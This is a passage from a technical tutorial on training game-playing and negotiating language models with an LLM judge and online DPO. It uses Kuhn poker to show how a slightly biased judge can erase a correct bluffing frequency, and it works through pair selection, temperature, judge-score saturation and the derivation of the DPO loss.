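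The first column is not enough to justify a rubric that rewards all eight tactics, because players who write more use more of every tactic. In the second column, giving reasons is associated with smaller gains. The tactics overlap, so the individual coefficients may be unreliable. Neither column shows cause and effect, since a player with a strong position may have more moves to discuss. Together, the tactics and the amount of text correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

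A judge can therefore recognise a tactic fairly accurately even when the rubric is wrong about the tactic's value. The rent rubric's item about the empty unit could have this problem. Li, Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on messages from players who had gained centres. The models' tactics became more like people's, but the study did not test whether the models played better.

Judging decisions makes sense for training when the judge has a reliable standard, such as a solver's figures. If the standard is only a plausible theory, results from many games are better evidence, though they take longer to collect.

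### When the best move depends on the opponent

Equilibrium play limits what any opponent can gain, but it does not take full advantage of a weak one. In *POKERBENCH*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a solver's decisions in no-limit Texas Hold'em. The model chose the solver's action in 81 percent of test positions, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4, but GPT-4 won the match between them by 22 big blinds (minimum bets) per 100 hands.

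The match lasted only 1,000 hands, so luck may explain the result. Another possible reason is an early bet that GPT-4 sometimes made, which good players rarely make and the training data hardly covered. According to the hand records, GPT-4 made this bet in 15 hands and won all of them. But in a larger test, where three versions of the fine-tuned model played each other for 50,000 hands per pairing, the version that agreed more with the solver won every time.

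Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. One player always throws rock, and the other throws rock half the time and scissors half the time. The second player is less exploitable (0.5 a round, compared with 1 for the first), but when the two play each other, it never wins and loses half the rounds.

A judge given only the current position has no information about the policy's opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that strong models stop randomising against weaker opponents and exploit their patterns instead. This is good play if the model predicts the opponent correctly but risky otherwise, so the judge needs the opponent's past moves or an explicit assumption about how the opponent plays. For a widely used model, it is prudent to assume that opponents will learn its patterns.

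### When the right answer is a mixture

Kuhn poker shows how a judge can do harm even when neither answer is a mistake. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet one chip. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses one chip, or two if a bet was called.

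The second player has only one equilibrium strategy:

- **With the king**, bet after a check and call after a bet.
- **With the queen**, check after a check and call a bet one time in three.
- **With the jack**, fold to a bet. After a check, bluff by betting one time in three.

The first player has many equilibrium strategies. In the simplest, they always check at first. If the second player then bets, the first player calls with the king, calls one time in three with the queen, and folds the jack. In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

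Suppose the second player holds the jack and the first player has checked. Checking loses one chip for certain, because the jack is the lowest card. A bluff wins one chip if the first player folds and loses two if they call. The first player is equally likely to hold the queen or the king and folds only the queen, two times in three. The chance of a fold is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the bluff earns

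$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -1.$$

Betting and checking both lose one chip on average, so neither is the better answer. The frequency still matters, because the first player can adapt to it. Let *b* be the probability that the second player bluffs here, and keep the rest of their strategy fixed. The first player's best reply then depends on their card:

- **Jack.** Checking and then folding to a bet loses one chip. Betting also loses one chip on average, so the value is −1 whatever *b* is.
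- **Queen.** Checking and then folding to a bet loses one chip against the king and earns 1 − 2*b* against the jack, for an average of −*b*. Checking and then calling loses two chips against the king and earns 1 + *b* against the jack, for an average of (*b* − 1)/2. Betting first earns −1/2, which is always worse than the better of these.
- **King.** Betting earns 1 against the jack, which folds, and 4/3 against the queen, which calls a third of the time. The average is 7/6. Checking and then calling earns 1 + *b* against the jack and 1 against the queen, for an average of 1 + *b*/2.

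The table gives the value of the first player's best choice with each card.

| First player's card | Second player never bluffs (*b* = 0) | Bluffs one time in three | Always bluffs (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 | 3/2 |
| Average | 1/18 | −1/18 | 1/6 |

If the second player never bluffs, the first player can safely fold the queen to every bet, and their average result rises from −1/18 to 1/18, a gain of 1/9 of a chip per hand. If the second player always bluffs, the first player calls with the queen and checks the king to invite a bet. Their average rises to 1/6, a gain of 2/9. In general, the second player's exploitability is

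$$\frac{1}{3}\left|\,b - \frac{1}{3}\,\right|.$$

A judge might compare two answers about whether to bet or check with a jack. One recommends checking, because the jack cannot win a showdown and a bet would risk another chip. The other recommends betting, because that is the only way to win. Both reasons are true. If the judge always prefers the same action, it pushes the policy towards never bluffing or always bluffing. Even a small bias is dangerous, because DPO can magnify it over repeated cycles.

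An ordinary accuracy test may miss this problem. The second player can face six decisions, with each of three cards after either a check or a bet, and four have a single correct action. A judge could get all four right and still train the policy to bluff badly. Solver-based tests can miss the problem too. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, kept only positions in which the solver chose one action more than half the time, and counted that action as the correct answer.

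Labels based on the result of a single hand do not solve the problem either. After a check, bluffing with the jack does better than checking by two chips a third of the time and worse by one chip two thirds of the time. The two actions earn the same on average, but a preference pair records only which one did better, so checking wins twice as many comparisons. Bluffing's one-third share of wins matches the correct bluffing frequency only by coincidence, and DPO does not simply copy the proportion of labels into the policy. At common settings, a two-to-one preference for checking can almost eliminate the bluff.

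Models already write the kind of argument that would mislead a judge here. In the matching pennies experiment, Foster found that models that had worked out the right mix sometimes chose one action because it had the higher probability. An action that should be played seven times out of eight looks sensible in any single answer, so a judge would need to see many answers to notice that the other action never appears.

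Wording can also change a model's argument. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models given a nearly identical version of matching pennies were much less likely to consider the equilibrium and instead tried to guess the opponent's thoughts.

The policy could show the judge its whole strategy in one answer by stating how often it will take each action, for example "bet one time in three", and letting a program make the random choice. Random-number tools help models follow frequencies that someone else has specified. In Foster's test, they reduced the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But the judge would still have to know whether one in three was right, and it would probably be guessing in any game that a solver can't handle.

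The alternative is to sample the same situation many times and count the actions. The wording must stay fixed because, when both actions had equal prizes, Foster's models nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Each action's overall share was close to half only because the experiment swapped the order.

### Which games suffer least and most

Judge-based training is safest in positions with one clearly best move, such as a forced checkmate in chess or a call with the king in Kuhn poker. A judge can still get these wrong, but a stronger judge or an engine's analysis can correct the mistake. Many poker decisions are of this kind. Zhuang and colleagues note that most hands are obvious folds, so folding every hand would have scored close to 90 percent in their test if they had kept the natural mix of positions.

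The risk is greatest in games with bluffing and hidden information, especially when the same opponents return and can learn the policy's patterns. Poker is the clearest example, but repeated price-setting has some of the same features. A stronger judge will not solve the problem if it must still prefer one of two actions when good play sometimes uses each.

Negotiation involves both kinds of decision. An offer above the café owner's $4,000 limit is wrong against any landlord, while the value of pretending to have a better offer elsewhere depends on how often the owner bluffs and whether the landlord can check. A designer can use the judge for the first kind and leave the second out of the preference pairs unless a solver or a large number of results can show which choice is better.

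## Sampling candidate answers and choosing the pairs

DPO learns only from the answers that end up in pairs. If the policy never writes a patient opening offer, the judge can't prefer one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model of training that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged when the pairs never include it. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers, but it does little to raise the probability of a strategy unlike anything in the pairs.

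### Choosing the positions

The current policy's own games are a natural source of training positions, because the policy will have to handle similar ones. Many of these positions are useless for training, though. Most poker hands are obvious folds, and if eight answers all fold, the judge can only compare their reasoning and wording. One filter that takes little compute is to sample a few answers first and keep the position only if they contain at least two different moves.

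In games with bluffing, this filter keeps a larger share of the positions where preferring one move does harm, because a policy that bluffs correctly also makes different moves with the same cards. If a solver is available, it can identify these positions. Otherwise, it is safer to drop a position when the judge scores two different moves almost equally.

In a negotiation, all the candidate replies should follow the same conversation, so that the judge's preference doesn't depend on how well earlier exchanges happened to go. GameTalk, a method for training models on conversational games, branches conversations for this purpose.

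With a fixed number of judge calls, sampling more answers per position means covering fewer positions. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) measured this trade-off on chat instructions with a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. A different reward model then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

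| Answers per prompt | Share of prompts used | Total scores, relative to the first row | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 58.2% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1 | 58.0% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 1 | 52.9% |
| 128 | All | 64 | 67.3% |

The first three results differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same setting. The fourth is clearly worse, but the last row shows that too few prompts caused this, not the number of answers. Four to eight answers per position therefore looks reasonable when judge calls are the main expense.

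A designer can also choose which pairs to label. In *ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the policy generates pairs of answers for every prompt, and an algorithm selects those where the policy's implied preference is most uncertain, favouring pairs unlike the ones already labelled. Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier selection methods on several models and preference datasets, though none of the datasets were about games. They intended the method for human labellers. It saves less with a judge that costs little to run, because selection requires extra computation for every candidate answer.

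### Temperature

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the policy gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, sampling at temperature *T* uses

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Higher values make unlikely tokens more common, and lower values make them rarer. Suppose the policy for one of the two cafés chooses its move with a single token, holding its price 95 percent of the time and cutting it 5 percent of the time.

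| Temperature | Chance that one answer cuts the price | Chance that at least one of eight does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 65% |

In practice, the model usually reaches its decision over hundreds of tokens of reasoning. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common throughout that reasoning, which causes arithmetic slips and broken sentences, so many pairs would contrast a sound answer with a garbled one. Jinnai and Honda sampled at 1.0. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to choose pairs as the number of samples grows, used 0.8. A temperature of 1.0 is a good starting point because it leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. If the moves are still nearly always the same, changing the prompt is usually better than raising the temperature much further.

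### Different strategies, not different wordings

Eight answers can easily all express the same strategy in different words. To detect this, a program can extract the move from each answer, such as the price or the bid, and group the answers by move. In negotiation, another model can sort the messages into a few types, such as concessions, questions and threats to leave.

If there are too few groups, the designer can vary the prompt, for example by telling the café owner in one version that the rival matches every price cut and in another that the rival is short of cash. The designer can also have the policy list several plans and then develop each one, or argue for each legal move in turn. The training pair should contain only the original prompt. The policy may assign the answer a very low probability under that prompt, which makes the pair more like offline data.

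Jinnai and Honda tested a way to select varied answers before any are scored. Their method picks two of 128 answers per prompt, balancing how typical each answer is against how much the two differ. The resulting model beat the original 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent when two answers were picked at random with the same amount of labelling. When the method ignored how much the answers differed, it picked two typical answers and the win rate fell to 55.3 percent, below random selection.

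They measured difference with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings would be a poor measure for poker, where two long answers can share almost every word but one ends with "call" and the other with "fold". Comparing the extracted moves avoids this problem.

### Rewarding exploration

Ordinary online training relies on the policy's randomness to find new answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that this is inefficient when the best behaviour is unlikely, and that the policy can get stuck on behaviour that is only decent. Exploration methods add a reward for trying unfamiliar answers.

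Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, base the reward on how often an answer has already appeared. Their method, COPO, trains the policy with DPO plus a bonus for answer *y* to prompt *x*:

$$\text{bonus}(x, y) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(x, y) + \lambda}}$$

Here *N(x, y)* is the number of earlier appearances, α sets the strength of the bonus, and λ keeps it finite. If λ is 1, a new answer earns the full α, an answer seen three times earns α/2, and one seen 99 times earns α/10. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so literal counts would nearly always be zero. COPO instead uses a small network, built on the language model, to estimate how familiar an answer is.

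Bai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version where the reward is a linear function of known features, the total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy grows roughly in proportion to √*T* after *T* rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If the judge were biased, the method would explore efficiently towards answers the judge rates highly, even where their true reward is low.

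COPO outperformed several other online methods on instruction-following and academic benchmarks when tested with Zephyr and Llama-3 models. An earlier method, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), favours unfamiliar answers that might earn a high reward, and it also improved Zephyr and Llama-3 models on such benchmarks. Neither result shows whether the bonus leads to new strategies or only to new phrasing. In a game with identifiable moves, a designer could count moves instead of texts, so that the bonus would reward only a change in play.

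In *Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose pairs to encourage better reasoning. The policy scores the reasoning in its own responses for coherence, depth and self-checking, and an existing reward model scores response quality. A weighted ranking combines the two scores, so that better reasoning decides between responses of comparable quality. The method substantially improved instruction-following. Hu and colleagues describe its results on academic benchmarks with checkable answers only as competitive, so the method may mainly improve the kind of quality that a reward model or judge measures.

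For games, it would be safer to check the answers before a judge compares the reasoning. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), which trains a model to evaluate images, uses a judge only when both sampled evaluations are correct. If exactly one is correct, it becomes the chosen answer regardless of its reasoning. In a game with known payoffs, a program could compare the moves first, and the judge would compare the reasoning only when both answers make the same move. Different moves of equal value, such as bluffing and checking in Kuhn poker, should not form a pair.

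### Which answers to pair

A designer can pair the best of the eight scored answers with the worst, a middling one or a random one, or can pair two answers at random. The designer can also use all 28 possible pairs, or only those whose scores differ by at least a set amount. Using all the pairs gives the most labels from the same scores, but the labels are not independent. A single overrated answer appears in seven pairs and can make most of their labels wrong.

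*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods seek the largest possible contrast between the two answers, while others favour minimal differences. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses convergence theory to study how to choose the answers. One proof shows that, for a short list of possible answers, the error in the policy's implied reward differences shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes exact preference probabilities, so it cannot show which pairs work best with a fallible judge.

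Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that the chosen answer matters most. The researchers used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these levels. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The results are corrected for answer length and come from the larger of the two prompt collections.

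| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected answer. When the chosen answers were identical, a much wider gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues also cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who found that pairing the best answer with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

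They went further and argued that online DPO is nearly the same as imitating the chosen answers. In the setting they analysed, however, the chosen answers are fixed in advance and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. In the method described here, the policy writes both, so the designer has to sample more answers to find better chosen ones.

Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more answers can make results worse. They used a reward model to score up to 400 answers per prompt and paired the highest with the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2 percent with 5 answers to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. They then kept the 400 answers but changed the pairs, choosing answers by how far their scores were from the average in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

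| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 SD below average | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 SD below average | 48.3% |
| Highest | Average | 48.2% |
| Highest | 1 SD above average | 42.3% |
| Highest | 2 SD above average | 28.4% |
| 2 SD above average | 2 SD below average | 50.7% |

The rejected answer can score anywhere from average to 2 standard deviations below average with little effect on the result. The trained model is worse when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one, or when it is the very worst of hundreds. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to extreme cases, since pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The worst of 400 answers may also have an obvious flaw, so the model would learn little from avoiding it.

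They fix this by using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen answer. All four models improved as the total number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in one model between 100 and 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for an answer 2 SD below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is only about 1.2 SD below on average, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. With eight samples, the lowest is about 1.4 SD below average, so simply pairing the best with the worst is reasonable.

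Developers also require a minimum gap between the scores of the paired answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on pairs of answers that a judge had scored from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, but kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. The minimum top score stops the policy from learning to imitate the best of a bad set. But for a difficult game position it may remove all the pairs, and the designer would then need a stronger policy or some worked examples.

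All these experiments concern chat and instruction-following. The results of Pan and Xiao also depend on scores from reward models, and an LLM judge may make different errors.

### How selection favours the judge's mistakes

The highest-scoring answer is usually better than average, but its score is also likely to be too high. To see how much, suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Across the answers to one position, both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, the error is independent of quality, and the answers are independent of one another. If the standard deviations of quality and error are σ<sub>q</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub>, then for the top-scoring of *n* answers

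$$\text{expected score} = m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{expected quality} = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For eight answers it is 1.42. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top answer scores 1.42 × √2 ≈ 2.0 above average. Half of that is quality and half is error. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the top answer scores 1.42 × √5 ≈ 3.2, of which only a fifth, about 0.6, is quality.

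| Answers | Top score (error SD 1) | Its true quality | Top score (error SD 2) | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Under these assumptions, taking more samples always improves the chosen answer but also increases the error in its score. With the less accurate judge, going from 8 answers to 100 raises the quality by about 0.5 and the error by about 1.9.

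If the judge makes very large errors in scoring a few answers, drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse. Suppose the first judge, with an error SD of 1, also adds 10 points whenever an answer contains a certain confident phrase, and that one answer in a hundred contains it, regardless of quality. The chance that at least one answer has the phrase is 18 percent with 20 samples and 63 percent with 100. An answer with the phrase almost always wins, so the expected quality of the top answer falls from about 1.1 with 20 samples to about 0.8 with 100, even though its average score rises sharply.

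The assumption that the judge's errors are independent of answer quality can also fail. If good players tend to sound cautious and the judge scores caution lower, better answers tend to lose points and the top-scored answer is worse than the formula predicts. An error that affects all eight answers equally does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Most of the decline that Xiao and colleagues found had a cause other than this effect. When they kept the highest-scoring of 400 answers and replaced only the rejected one, the win rate rose from 42.0 to 49.1 percent. Their reward model's top choices were evidently still useful.

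The same bell-curve model shows how often the chosen answer is truly the better one when the pairs come from eight answers.

| Pair | Correct labels, error SD 1 | Correct labels, error SD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 75% | 65% |
| Best and a random other | 83% | 71% |
| Best and worst | 96% | 83% |

This gives best-against-worst pairs an advantage when the judge is inaccurate, provided that one answer really is better. Requiring a minimum score gap helps for the same reason. With an error SD of 1, the judge is right about 60 percent of the time when the scores differ by 0.5, and 84 percent when they differ by 2. But the confident phrase in the example produces very large gaps, so a minimum gap would keep those wrong labels and discard some pairs with close scores that the phrase didn't affect.

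### Ties and saturated scores

A tie for the top score still leaves a usable pair if another answer scored lower. The LLM-jp developers chose at random among the answers tied for highest, and took up to two from those tied for lowest. Random selection is better than a fixed rule such as taking the longest answer, because the policy would learn the rule. If all the answers tie, the position should produce no pair, because picking a winner at random would add noise and different moves may be equally good.

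Frequent ties are a sign of saturation, where the judge gives nearly every answer the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, observed saturation while training a model to write plans for programming problems. A second, fixed model turned each plan into code, and tests checked the code. Half the reward came from the test result. The other half was a score for the plan's reasoning, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's chance of success. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the reasoning, 573 of 600 plans received the maximum.

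The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues prove a lemma about what happens if the judge gives every answer in a group the same score *c*. Let *q* be the chance of success with a given plan and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance without one. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0.$$

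The last term is the same for the whole group, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average reward. Plans with a higher chance of success still rank higher, exactly as they would without the judge.

In the experiment, the judge did not visibly improve the results. The average share of programming problems solved was 51.5 percent with the judge's score, 52.3 percent with test results alone, and 54.9 percent with a reward model trained to score reasoning. The lemma predicts about the same result for the first two, so the small difference may be chance or noise from the few plans that scored below the maximum.

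Saturation is a bigger problem for DPO when the judge is the only source of labels, because there is no test result to fall back on. If 95.5 percent of answers receive the top score, as in that experiment, and the exceptions occur at random, all eight answers tie in about 69 percent of positions. In most of the other positions, the rejected answer lost a point and the chosen answer is picked at random from the rest. DPO treats a preference for 10 over 9 the same as a preference for 10 over 2. Dai and colleagues' poker judge gave their best system nearly full marks, so it might have had this problem if they had used it for training.

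A designer can check for saturation before training by counting the positions in which all the answers tie. Harder positions, stricter rubric items and scores averaged over the judge's probabilities can all reduce the number of ties. Having the judge compare answers directly also forces a choice, but it brings back position bias, and the choice is mostly noise when the answers are equally good.

Han and colleagues solved this by training their reward model on groups of solutions to the same maths problem. Each group had one sound solution and several copies with planted errors. On unseen problems, the model scored the sound solution above a flawed one 99 percent of the time. A policy's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, but the same approach could work for games. A program could alter the pot odds or the rival's costs in a sound analysis, and the judge could learn to tell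 the altered versions from the original.

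## The DPO update and the repeated training loop

After the judge marks one answer as chosen and another as rejected, DPO raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the change depends on beta and on how consistently the judge prefers one kind of answer, so even a slight preference can have a very large effect if it is steady.

### From a reward to a loss

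Rafailov and colleagues started from the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let *r(x, y)* be the reward, π the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

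The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Beta sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

The two terms combine into one expression:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \text{where } \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

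Dividing by *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *Z(x)* does not depend on the policy. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when π equals π\*. The best policy therefore gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by *e*<sup>r/β</sup> and divided by *Z(x)*.

Calculating *Z(x)* would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

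$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single score and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 percent. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels *Z(x)*, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model. For a chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>*, DPO minimises

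$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right].$$

### What one update does

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin *m* is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose an update raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 nat and lowers the rejected answer's by 1 nat. (A change of 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms, multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72.) With beta at 0.1, the margin becomes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598.

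The gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with the same weight, βσ(−*m*). This weight is largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin *m* grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The weight on the update, σ(−*m*), shrinks slowly. With beta at 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the two log-probabilities have moved apart by 22 nats. Spread across two answers of 400 tokens each, that shift is less than 0.03 nats per token. If the answers differ in a single token, such as "bet" or "check", the same shift changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of more than three billion.

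### How a slight preference becomes a habit

When the same two actions come up many times, the judge's verdicts will not all agree. Let *p* be the share of comparisons in which it prefers action *a* to action *b*. The average loss is −*p* log σ(*m*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*m*), which is lowest when σ(*m*) = *p*. Writing out the margin gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

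In Kuhn poker, the second player should bluff with a jack one time in three. Suppose the policy already does so, but the judge prefers checking in 60 percent of comparisons. With a beta of 0.1, DPO shifts the log-odds towards checking by log(0.6/0.4)/0.1 = 4.05 nats. The odds of a bluff fall from 0.5 to 0.0087, and the bluffing rate falls from 33 percent to about 0.9 percent.

| Judge prefers checking | Bluffing rate, beta 1 | Bluffing rate, beta 0.1 | Bluffing rate, beta 0.01 |
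|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 51% | 32% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 55% | 29% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| 67% | 20% | 0.04% | almost 0 |

This calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, the reference model stays fixed, both actions keep appearing in the pairs, and the judge's preference does not depend on the reasoning around the move. Real training usually stops before the minimum, and an update for one position also affects others. The table shows how far the loss would move the policy under these assumptions, so a particular run may end with different values.

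If the judge always prefers the same action, the loss has no minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then gives the other action zero probability, whatever the value of beta. A small sample can produce the same effect by chance. If a judge prefers one action 80 percent of the time and there are only three pairs for a position, all three labels favour that action in 51 percent of cases.

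Majority voting makes this worse when neither action is better, and helps only when one is. Five independent votes turn a 60 percent preference for checking into 68 percent, and the bluffing rate at the minimum drops to 0.02 percent.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. For two actions, the log-odds shift by (*p* − 0.5)/τ, where τ corresponds to DPO's beta. With τ at 0.1, a 60 percent preference against bluffing cuts the bluffing rate to 16 percent, compared with 0.9 percent under DPO. A unanimous preference cuts it to 0.3 percent, compared with zero under DPO. IPO therefore does less damage, but it still moves a policy that was already playing correctly.

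### The loop

The full procedure alternates between collecting pairs and updating the policy.

1. **Make two copies of the starting policy.** One is the reference model. The other is the generator, which writes the answers.
2. **Collect pairs.** Draw a batch of positions, sample answers from the generator, and have the judge score or compare them. Skip positions that yield no usable pair.
3. **Update the policy.** Calculate the DPO loss on the batch and take one gradient step.
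4. **Synchronise the generator.** After every *s* steps, copy the updated policy into it.
5. **Refresh the reference model, if at all.** After a longer interval, replace it with the current policy.
6. **Save a checkpoint and repeat.** Stop when results on held-back positions no longer improve.

Training is fully online when *s* = 1, semi-online when *s* is larger, and offline if the generator never changes. Semi-online training saves time when answers are long, because the generator can produce many answers in parallel while the policy is still learning from earlier ones.

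Guo and colleagues used the fully online version with a fixed reference model and a beta of 0.1. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9 and averaged the judge's scores over both orders of the two answers. They computed the gradient as if each labelled pair were fixed data, although changing the policy changes which answers it will write and which labels they will receive.

Refreshing the reference model lets the policy drift further. With a fixed reference, the formula for the log-odds limits the total shift, but after a refresh the same preference acts again from the new starting point. If training reaches the minimum each time, *k* rounds shift the log-odds *k* times as far as one round, the same as dividing beta by *k*. A judge that prefers checking over bluffing just 51 percent of the time would cut the bluffing rate from 33 percent to 25 percent after one round, 6 percent after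 five and 0.9 percent after ten.

Drift slows as one action disappears, because fewer pairs of sampled answers contain different moves. Two sampled answers differ in their move 44 percent of the time when the bluffing rate is 33 percent, but less than 2 percent of the time when it is 0.9 percent. This shortage of mixed pairs also makes it hard to bring the bluff back, even with a better judge.

A refresh can also keep training stable. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that online DPO on maths problems could collapse into very short answers without refreshes, with a lower reward on held-out problems. Short answers were more often correct at the start, and the unstable run exaggerated this pattern. They refreshed the reference model together with the generator for maths, where a program checked the answers, but kept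 it fixed for chat, where a reward model scored them.

This split is also sensible for games. When a judge is the only source of labels, starting with a fixed reference model is safer, and refreshing it makes sense only after real game results have improved.

### Online against offline training

Guo and colleagues provided early evidence for online training. On a summarisation task, offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters choosing among summaries from online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement learning methods preferred the online DPO summary 58 percent of the time. But offline DPO learned from human labels collected earlier and online DPO learned from a large model's labels, so the comparison changed the source of the labels as well as the sampling.

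Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed much of that difference by using the IPO loss for both versions and training the online version's preference model on the same pairs that the offline version used. A separate preference model served as the ground truth. At equal distance from the starting model, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. Both versions eventually got worse as they moved further away.

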